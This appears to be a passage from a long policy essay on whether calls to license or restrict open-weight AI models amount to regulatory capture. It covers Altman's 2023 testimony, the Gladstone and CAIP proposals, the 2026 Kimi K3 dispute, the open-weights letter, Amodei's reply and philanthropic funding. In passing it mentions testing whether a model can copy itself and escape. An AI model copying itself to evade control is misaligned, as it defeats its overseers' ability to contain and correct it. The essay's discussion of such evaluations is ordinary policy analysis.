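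In October 2023 Yann LeCun wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". The post, which Tangermann reported in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, also mentioned "fear-mongering campaigns", which sounds as if LeCun thought the fear was invented. But the same autumn he told the Financial Times that the leading companies had a "superiority complex" and believed only they could be trusted to develop AI safely, as The Decoder reported. People who believe that are perhaps arrogant, but they aren't pretending to be afraid. By December LeCun was worried that fellow scientists' talk of doomsday was helping those who wanted to ban open-source research, according to The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed*. The charge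 that supporters of a ban were using other people's fears fits the facts better, since many of the scientists he was arguing with did not work for the labs.

In *Keep Open Source Free!*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2023) wrote that some companies that would rather not compete with open source were exaggerating the risks, as were some nonprofits and individuals, and that this gave legislators cover for rules that would hamper open source. After talking to officials that November, he added that some people in the United States had a motive unrelated to profit. They wanted to slow the spread of open models to keep them from the country's adversaries. Ng disagreed with them, but his description fits Gladstone, whose report was commissioned by the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, better than the accusation against companies does.

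### The accusations against Anthropic

By late 2025, the main target of this charge was Anthropic. In November the company reported that attackers had used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would put open models at a disadvantage. The article also quoted David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

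Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people read its report, so LeCun was right to want better evidence than the company's word. Eight months later, AISI, which sells no models, provided some of that evidence with its simulated attacks. The results don't confirm Anthropic's account of the November attack, but they make it hard to argue that the company invented the danger.

LeCun went further in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He said companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" and called anyone who blocked the technology as too dangerous a "medieval obscurantist". French Tech Journal's account of the talk, *LLM-pilled*, mentions no bill or proposal that he cited as an example. Anthropic did decline to sign the industry letter in favour of open weights that summer, but that does not show it was trying to outlaw them.

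At the same fair, LeCun attacked the US government's order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, comparing it to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The order is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic was capturing its regulators, since it restricted the company's best products and suggests that the company had limited control over officials. It doesn't refute the theory, because a company can seek one rule and be subjected to another.

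### Whether the large labs asked for licensing

Objectors who apply the charge to the 2024 proposals rely on three premises: that the large labs asked for licensing, that licensing would burden open developers more than closed ones, and that the people who drafted the proposals were acting for the labs.

The best evidence for the first premise is Altman's testimony at the 2023 hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Senator John Kennedy later asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent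 experts.

However, Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't require a licensing agency and that he was thinking of much more powerful ones. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law should cover, he said it should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source models. He thought a limit based on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Gladstone and CAIP proposed duties for models much less capable than the best of their day, so they were asking for much more than Altman had.

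A suspicious listener could answer that the exemption conceded little. Altman proposed to exempt only models too weak to compete with OpenAI's best, so an open model that caught up would have lost its exemption. He also told Senator Cory Booker that only a "relatively small number of providers" would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had advantages because there would be fewer companies to watch. He thought customers would still have enough choice. This outcome is close to what Andreessen accused the labs of wanting, although Altman presented it as a safety argument.

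The other two witnesses make the hearing look less like a united industry asking for a cartel. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted the idea of a new agency and wanted rules on particular uses of AI, though she softened a little under questioning. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the labs, proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. He evidently distrusted the companies he wanted regulated, since he also feared that a few companies might come to shape what people believe.

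Altman had changed his position by his next major appearance, in May 2025. He asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025). He said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to the introduction to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of that hearing. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz quoted Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington.

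In June 2026 Altman asked Congress to spend more on government testing of AI but not to require companies to get approval before a release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* called this consistent with OpenAI's earlier positions. It is consistent with the company's position in 2025 and its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, but not with what Altman said in 2023.

The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI saw licensing mainly as protection from open models. Those models were much closer in capability to OpenAI's by 2025 than in 2023, so the protection would have been more valuable. Perhaps Altman meant what he said in 2023 and later changed his mind, or perhaps he expected little from Congress and saw little risk in sounding responsible. Either way, the premise is true of one leading lab at one time, but it poorly describes what the large AI companies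 have wanted since.

### Whether licensing would burden open developers more

This premise is much stronger, partly because an application costs about the same whatever the applicant's size. If testing, lawyers and paperwork for one permit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the permit, while a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 25 percent.

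The conditions mattered more than the expense. For example, OpenAI could have met CAIP's shutdown condition largely with procedures it already had, but an open developer could not have met it no matter how much it spent.

The charge that licensing would favor big companies over small ones is only partly right. The open model most likely to have needed CAIP's permits in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, belonged to Meta, one of the largest companies in the world. Most small developers trained models that neither proposal would have licensed. They stood to lose indirectly, because many start-ups build their products on open weights from larger companies. Without those weights, they would have had to rent a model from OpenAI or one of its few competitors, at whatever price those companies charged.

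CAIP's rules would also have burdened the leading closed labs more than closed companies with slightly less advanced models. Any model at or very near the frontier counted as high-concern, so OpenAI would have needed permits for every major release, while a rival with a somewhat weaker model might have needed none. Lawmakers sometimes favour small firms. Stigler's own figures on oil import quotas show that the smallest refineries received a quota of 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. CAIP similarly favoured open-source projects by exempting them from application fees, although this did not remove the main obstacle they faced.

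### Whether Gladstone and CAIP were acting for the labs

Stigler's study of truck weights suggests a way to test this premise. If the labs had shaped the proposals, some of the details should make sense only as protection for the labs, just as the lower weight limit for trucks that served two railway stations made sense only as protection for the railways. The thresholds are the obvious place to look, because a lab that wanted to use safety rules against its competitors would have set them so that the rules covered open models but not its own.

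Gladstone's example thresholds would have restricted the leading labs. The ban on training with 10^25 FLOP or more would have covered GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and probably Anthropic's Claude 3, the best products of all three labs. Gladstone also published lab employees' complaints about their own companies, which would be odd for an industry front. One account described a lab that tested new agents with no monitoring or controls, even though it didn't understand their abilities well.

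One reading of the proposal gives the critics more support. The cap that Time reported, just above GPT-4 and Gemini, would have stopped anyone from building a better model, so the leading companies could have kept their position for as long as the cap lasted. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about the 10^25 limit and said he did not want to give existing models a permanent monopoly. But the labs had raised billions of dollars to build much stronger models than GPT-4, and a freeze would have protected their current sales while preventing them from building the models that investors had funded.

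CAIP's bill contains evidence both for and against the charge. It exempted existing systems, which is a classic way to favour companies already in a market, though the exemption would also have covered the Llama models already in circulation. But the bill would have exposed the labs to strict liability and punitive damages, and let the government halt their work in an emergency. A company seeking an advantage over Meta would be unlikely to ask for such a law.

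Gladstone and CAIP may still have had interests of their own. Gladstone briefs officials on AI, and officials who worry more about AI will probably want more briefings. CAIP depended on donors, and the text of its proposal can't show whether any of them had stakes in the labs. But the two proposals give little support to the claim that either organization was working for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The idea that they took their fears from the labs doesn't explain the proposals well either, because the plans would have seriously harmed the labs.

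### An agency captured after it opens

The charge holds up best as a warning that companies could capture the regulator after it is set up, because that doesn't depend on who wrote the proposals or why. Mowshowitz, who supported most of both plans, called this one of the better arguments against regulating AI, though he thought people often took it much too far. He accepted that the big labs were the ones the rules as written would hurt. But he wrote that once an agency exists, those companies could work the system to their advantage, and he wished Gladstone's report had addressed this.

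Regulatory capture might happen without any corruption, because an agency that licenses advanced models needs people who understand them, and most of those people work for the labs. In 2023 Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Officials also have their own interests. Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise the trouble they face from mistakes, enforcement and displeased legislators. For an AI regulator, the safe decision would usually be to approve a company that has passed several times before and to refuse an unknown one with an unusual plan. CAIP's bill would have made such decisions easier by letting officials score an applicant's reputation.

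Both proposals left many of the important decisions until later. Gladstone sensibly let regulators revise the thresholds, but each revision would also have given companies a chance to lobby, and the largest could have sent the most experts. CAIP had tried to protect its rules by making them easier to tighten than to loosen. This would have helped against a lab that wanted lenient treatment, but not against the kind of capture Stigler described, in which established companies favour strict rules because the rules keep others out.

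Advocates have several answers. Mowshowitz thought the risk of capture was worth taking because the alternative was to let dangerous models spread without any control. He also argued that licensing a small number of very large training runs requires less government than dealing with dangerous weights once they are everywhere, when officials might have to police any computer able to run a model. On Peltzman's version of the theory, an advocate can admit that licensing would reduce competition and still support it, as most people support safety tests for drugs even though the tests favour large drug companies.

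These answers are persuasive if the models are that dangerous and the agency could keep them out of circulation. By 2026 the evidence of danger was better than in 2024, at least for cyberattacks, but the strongest open models now came from China, where an American agency had no power to refuse permits. The safety benefits of an American licence had therefore become less certain. It would still have done about as much harm to open developers in the United States, because the agency could have refused permits to American companies that wanted to compete with the Chinese ones.

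The problem has persisted without a licensing agency. OpenAI let the government review its Astra model before release in 2026, under a voluntary arrangement the White House had set up that June. "But we of course did it," Altman told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so companies outside the process could learn little about what the government expected. CAIP's permit system would at least have had criteria written into law, deadlines, and a right to appeal refusals.

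## What the opponents of a ban stood to gain

Companies that publish weights or build on them could profit from defeating a ban, just as companies that keep their weights private could profit from one. Andreessen had argued that anyone who earns a salary by spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By the same test, many of the objectors would be bootleggers too, including Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Andreessen's own firm.

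### How companies profit from models they give away

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A company that sells ink, for example, wants printers to be cheap. AI models are complements to many products, and the companies that sell those products want models to cost as little as possible.

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that, after years of working under Apple's rules for phone apps, he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system again. Outside developers would also improve Llama and make it cheaper to run, and Meta could use their work. A good free model also limits what OpenAI and Google can charge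 for theirs.

Chipmakers gain because every model needs chips, whoever trained it. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that open weights could spread AI around the world and so raise Nvidia's sales. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, also suggested that the many smaller users of open models might eventually matter more to Nvidia, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its biggest customers, are building their own chips to rely on it less. Nvidia has also put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that published its first open-weight model in October 2026, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

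Venture investors own shares in start-ups, which are cheaper to launch when the model is free. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), who work at Andreessen Horowitz, make this point in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They cite an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. Much of that money would have come out of closed developers' revenue. Andreessen Horowitz has backed Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish weights, but it has also invested in OpenAI, so its interests are mixed.

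Companies that build applications had the clearest gain. Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for a coding tool and pays a closed lab $12 of that for the model. If an open model does the work for $4, the start-up's margin doubles from $8 to $16. Even if it never switches, it can use the open model to bargain with the lab. Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built its latest product on an open model from Moonshot (NPR, 2026). Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the business would welcome.

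Hosting platforms have the most to lose. Hugging Face distributes open models, and cloud companies such as Together AI rent out computers that run them. A strict ban would take away the newest and most capable models they offer.

### Meta's change of policy

Meta became less enthusiastic about open release once it hoped to build the best models itself. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory. It kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions.

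Zuckerberg's stated reason resembles the one advocates had given in 2024, and he may have meant it, but the commercial explanation fits at least as well. A company that is behind gives up little by publishing its model and may win over developers, but it has more to protect once it has spent billions of dollars on catching up. Either way, Meta's support for open weights in 2024 was partly a business decision, and Meta could reverse it when its business changed.

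LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company. He was still attacking restrictions on open models the following summer, after Meta had begun to keep its best model closed. This is fairly good evidence that he had not been arguing for open models just because Meta paid him.

### Money for elections

Some objectors also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, chiefly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. By the end of that year, it said it had raised $125 million. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026. Brockman separately gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a super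 PAC that supports President Trump, according to Forlini. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that favours AI safety rules.

These sums are far larger than Gladstone's $250,000 contract, but little of the money was specifically about open weights. The first candidate Leading the Future announced it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a law mainly about safety plans and incident reports. Brockman's company sells mostly closed models, but he and the investors both wanted light AI regulation, ideally under one federal law instead of fifty state ones. The spending is weak evidence that these donors cared about openness, though it does show how much AI rules in general mattered to them.

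### Kimi K3 and the talk of curbs

The commercial interests became most visible in July 2026. On the 16th Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, at a much lower price. American and British government testers soon found it well behind those models at hacking, but by then investors and officials were alarmed.

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to act against Chinese models for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four plans from the previous year:

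- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- The Commerce Department also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
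- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese labs.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 one of them, the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence.

In the new round, the president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The New York Times reported the debate, citing more than half a dozen officials and industry figures, and The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarised its report. These measures would have limited which foreign models Americans could use or sell, but not which weights they could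 publish.

The administration's main complaint was about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that he was also careful to defend ordinary distillation and open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

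American companies disagreed about whether to restrict Chinese open-source models. An OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, while a group of start-ups asked the White House not to restrict the models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). In an interview published as Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road". He argued that free models introduce more people to AI and that many of them will later pay for a better, more convenient closed service. David Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, writing that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

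Some evidence supports Sacks's accusation. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. A source close to the administration also told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" came every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. The source was anonymous and named no company, and a lab's allies may want things that the lab does not.

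### The July letter and who signed it

On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Replit and Andreessen Horowitz. Three days after the letter appeared, on the following Monday, Moonshot made Kimi K3's weights available for download (GZERO Media, 2026).

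Nvidia and the other signatories made four main arguments. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. They increase competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers who hold the weights can keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

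The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They thought the answer was to test models and aim protections at "real and demonstrated harms" rather than prohibit open weights. They wanted the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, support shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also asked officials not to confuse legitimate distillation with theft.

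Stigler looked for details in truck rules that made sense only as protection for the railways. The letter has few such details, but its requests do suit its signatories. Public money for computing power would buy a lot of Nvidia chips, and a lenient rule on distillation would benefit smaller developers who train on other models' outputs. Both requests also have public-interest justifications, as limits on heavy trucks did.

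Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter over the weekend. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* counted 77 organisations soon afterwards, and a later copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270 names, including Amazon's. On the Monday, Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models as tools for defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) remarked that a company's business model helps predict its position, since sellers of chips and hardware gain from every extra model and closed labs do not.

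OpenAI's signature doesn't fit that rule very well. Forlini suggests the company was worried about officials deciding which models anyone may offer. It had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and had watched the government force two of Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI also gave up little by signing. As Shepard noted, the letter did not mention China or Moonshot, so a company could endorse open weights in general and still want limits on Chinese ones. The letter also did not commit anyone to publishing a model, which made it easy for Meta to sign.

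### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including Sacks, took this as proof that the company was hiding a business motive behind safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He accepted that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but thought it would not stop criminals.

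Amodei's biggest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger, because the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear was misuse and loss of control, where he thought open weights potentially riskier than closed ones. He proposed three measures:

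1. **Chip controls.** The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should stop smuggling. China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American labs without them.
2. **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would normally allow. Amodei thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
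3. **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

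All three measures would also help Anthropic. Chip controls would slow the competitors that undercut its prices, a crackdown on distillation would protect its models from copying, and it already tests its models for these risks. But Amodei rejected a ban, which would have protected American labs most directly. That is some evidence that he wasn't acting only out of self-interest, although most of the industry had come out against a ban by 27 July, so he gave up little. Ramaswamy and Perault had listed his Senate testimony about bioweapons among the calls for aggressive regulation, but warning that criminals could misuse open models is not the same as asking for a ban.

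### Whether a test for everyone would treat everyone alike

In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya found Amodei's position defensible in principle, but thought that a rich lab could absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It called the exemption for less capable models a genuine attempt to deal with this and "the right structure". The exemption's effect depends on where the threshold is set, which the firm did not want AI labs to decide alone. Mishcon de Reya also has an interest in the outcome, since its staff use open models for confidential material and for security work that closed models refuse to do.

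As with CAIP's permits, cost is probably a smaller problem than what happens when a model fails a test. Suppose a closed model and an open one both fail because they can help with a biological weapon. The closed developer can add a classifier that blocks the dangerous requests, then test again and pass. The open developer would have to remove the ability from the weights themselves, which nobody can yet do reliably. The same standard would therefore let the closed model through and block the open one.

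Amodei would presumably say that this is the right result if the second model is more dangerous. He wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentioned new research, partly Anthropic's own, on training models in separable modules. But he did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. If nobody may publish it, mandatory testing is a de facto ban for the most capable open models, much like CAIP's permits but with a narrower and better-justified trigger. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggested that the government could require both open and closed models to pass such tests for access to the American market.

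Amodei also admitted that testing would work only if it were global and included China. Until then, the burden would fall on American open developers while Chinese ones kept publishing.

### What the administration did next

The administration backed away from broad curbs. After the protests, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times account, and people in the industry expected no drastic action before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

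On 4 August the White House told developers that it would exclude open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme, under which the government may examine a closed model with strong hacking capabilities for up to 30 days before its wider release. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He dismissed a traditional regulatory system, saying it would be out of date within 48 hours.

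The leading closed labs faced a nominally voluntary government review, while their open competitors did not. People who feared regulatory capture had predicted nearly the opposite. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models." In the same article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian warned that leaving open models out could help Chinese developers.

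Amodei continued to argue for regulation in a long post on X in mid-August, saying that the choice between regulatory capture and the wide distribution of AI was a false one (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) responded in its headline that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

The government did restrict Chinese models, but for narrower purposes. In October it banned DeepSeek from most of its own systems and asked agencies to remove technology built with it (Gonzalez 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). Congress was considering wider limits on purchasing. Zhou described a House bill that would stop agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, and a section of the Senate's defence bill that would also cover models derived from them. An American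 start-up that had fine-tuned a Chinese model could lose its government customers under either measure. As of mid-October the administration had put none of the open-model developers on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own defences, which it said cut the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

Amodei got most of what he wanted on chips. In November the Commerce Department limited sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Amodei expected chip controls to make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. If he is right, the controls could delay the strongest open models without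 any rule about publishing weights.

### How much an interest should count

Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread, but that doesn't change the fact that an American ban couldn't remove a file from a server in Shanghai. It is a fallacy to reject an argument because of who benefits from it, and both sides committed it when they pointed to a company's revenue instead of answering its argument.

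An interest does matter when people have to take someone's word. How much it matters depends on whether the person would have said the same thing anyway:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that open models make company networks safer. If a chipmaker has a 95 percent chance of saying so when it is true and a 90 percent chance when it is false, its statement raises the probability only from 50 to about 51 percent. If a closed lab has a 30 percent chance of saying so when it is true and a 3 percent chance when it is false, its statement raises the probability from 50 to about 91 percent.

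Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight, and the exchange in July produced several. Companies that profit from open weights admitted that nobody can recall them after release. Amodei, who competes with open models, admitted that they help competition and give customers more control, and that a ban would shield his company. These points are probably safe to accept. The claim that openness helps defenders on balance is less safe, because the signatories would gain if people believed it and Anthropic would gain if they didn't. Tests by bodies that sell no models, such as AISI, are better evidence on that question than either side's assurances.

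The number of signatories matters less than it seems. Most of the 270 or so companies sell chips, cloud services or applications, or invest in companies that do, and cheaper models would help nearly all of them. Their signatures are good evidence of what a ban would cost the industry, which they know better than anyone, but much weaker evidence about the risk. Most of them have no special knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks, and they would probably have signed whether or not the risk was serious.

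## Who paid for the advocacy

Philanthropists were paying for work on catastrophic AI risk years before anyone drafted a bill about model weights. Objectors viewed that money with the same suspicion that advocates had for Nvidia's chip sales. Neil Chilson had presented CAIP's bill as a product of effective altruism, and some in Washington were already making the broader charge that a few billionaires had paid to make lawmakers afraid of AI, to the benefit of companies they had invested in.

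### Hidden interests, control and uniformity

One worry among critics of this funding is hidden interest, where a donor stands to gain from a policy and the public doesn't know it. Checking for this means looking at the donor's investments and at what the donor and the recipient disclosed. Another worry is control, where the donor decides what the recipient concludes. Good evidence of control would be conditions attached to a grant, or a group changing its position to get or keep the money.

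The last concern is uniformity of opinion, which can arise even if no donor stands to gain and every recipient is sincere. Suppose ten think tanks have five experts each, and the experts at three of them worry mainly about AI catastrophe. A senator who picks an expert at random has a 30 percent chance of picking one with that worry. If a donor then pays for those three think tanks to grow to 30 experts each, the chance rises to 72 percent (90 out of 125) without anyone changing their mind.

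### Politico's investigation

The charge became widely known in October 2023 through Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused mainly on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

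Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. The three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law with Senator Josh Hawley, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government.

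Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gives the cost of the first group of fellows as $2,869,940 in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. That is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including training and grants to some of the host organisations. Five fellows went to government offices and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits. One host, the Center for Democracy and Technology, later told the government that licensing the publication of weights was constitutionally risky, so the hosts evidently did not all favour restricting open models.

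The critics Bordelon quoted had different objections. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy staff in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

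Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said the influence was "all kind of hidden" and compared it to the network that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to deal with the AI systems already in use, so their complaints don't support the case against AI rules in general.

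### The replies from Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy before they could set up their own organisation. He said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows even then. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select people for their belief in long-term risks. Both men pointed to other bodies that pay for fellows in Congress, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Their examples show that the practice is common, but it can still create a conflict of interest.

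Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine said the total for fellows was still "in flux". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the cost of the first group of fellows.

Bordelon also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Preferring applicants who care about a subject is very different from telling them what to conclude about it, but it does affect who advises senators. It therefore supports the worry that these advisers think alike better than the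 worry that their funder controls them.

Venkatasubramanian's word "hidden" was partly fair. Horizon published its fellows' biographies, and Good Ventures names the first 15 fellows and their hosts, but the Good Ventures list does not show that Moskovitz had invested in an AI company.

### Links to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had connections to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the Anthropic connection gave its main donor, Moskovitz, a clear financial interest. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which Levine described as a grant for safety work that bought no shares. In 2016, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Altman therefore had a reason to want Asana to succeed, but Moskovitz got no stake in OpenAI from the deal. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member.

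Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, as part of a $124 million funding round. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors, though Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.

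Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reasons he gave money away, and that any returns would go back into philanthropy. If he keeps this promise, he won't get richer from Anthropic's success, but his foundation will have more to spend on causes he believes in, so he still has some stake in how the company does.

Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich labs and so help start-ups and independent researchers. He left out developers of open models, who could not have met some of CAIP's permit conditions however much they spent.

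Anthropic's position fits poorly with the theory that this network was working on its behalf. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's chief executive did want licensing at the time, but Open Philanthropy said it had no equity in OpenAI. A donor hoping to profit from Anthropic would more likely have backed policies that Anthropic supported.

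### RAND and the think tanks

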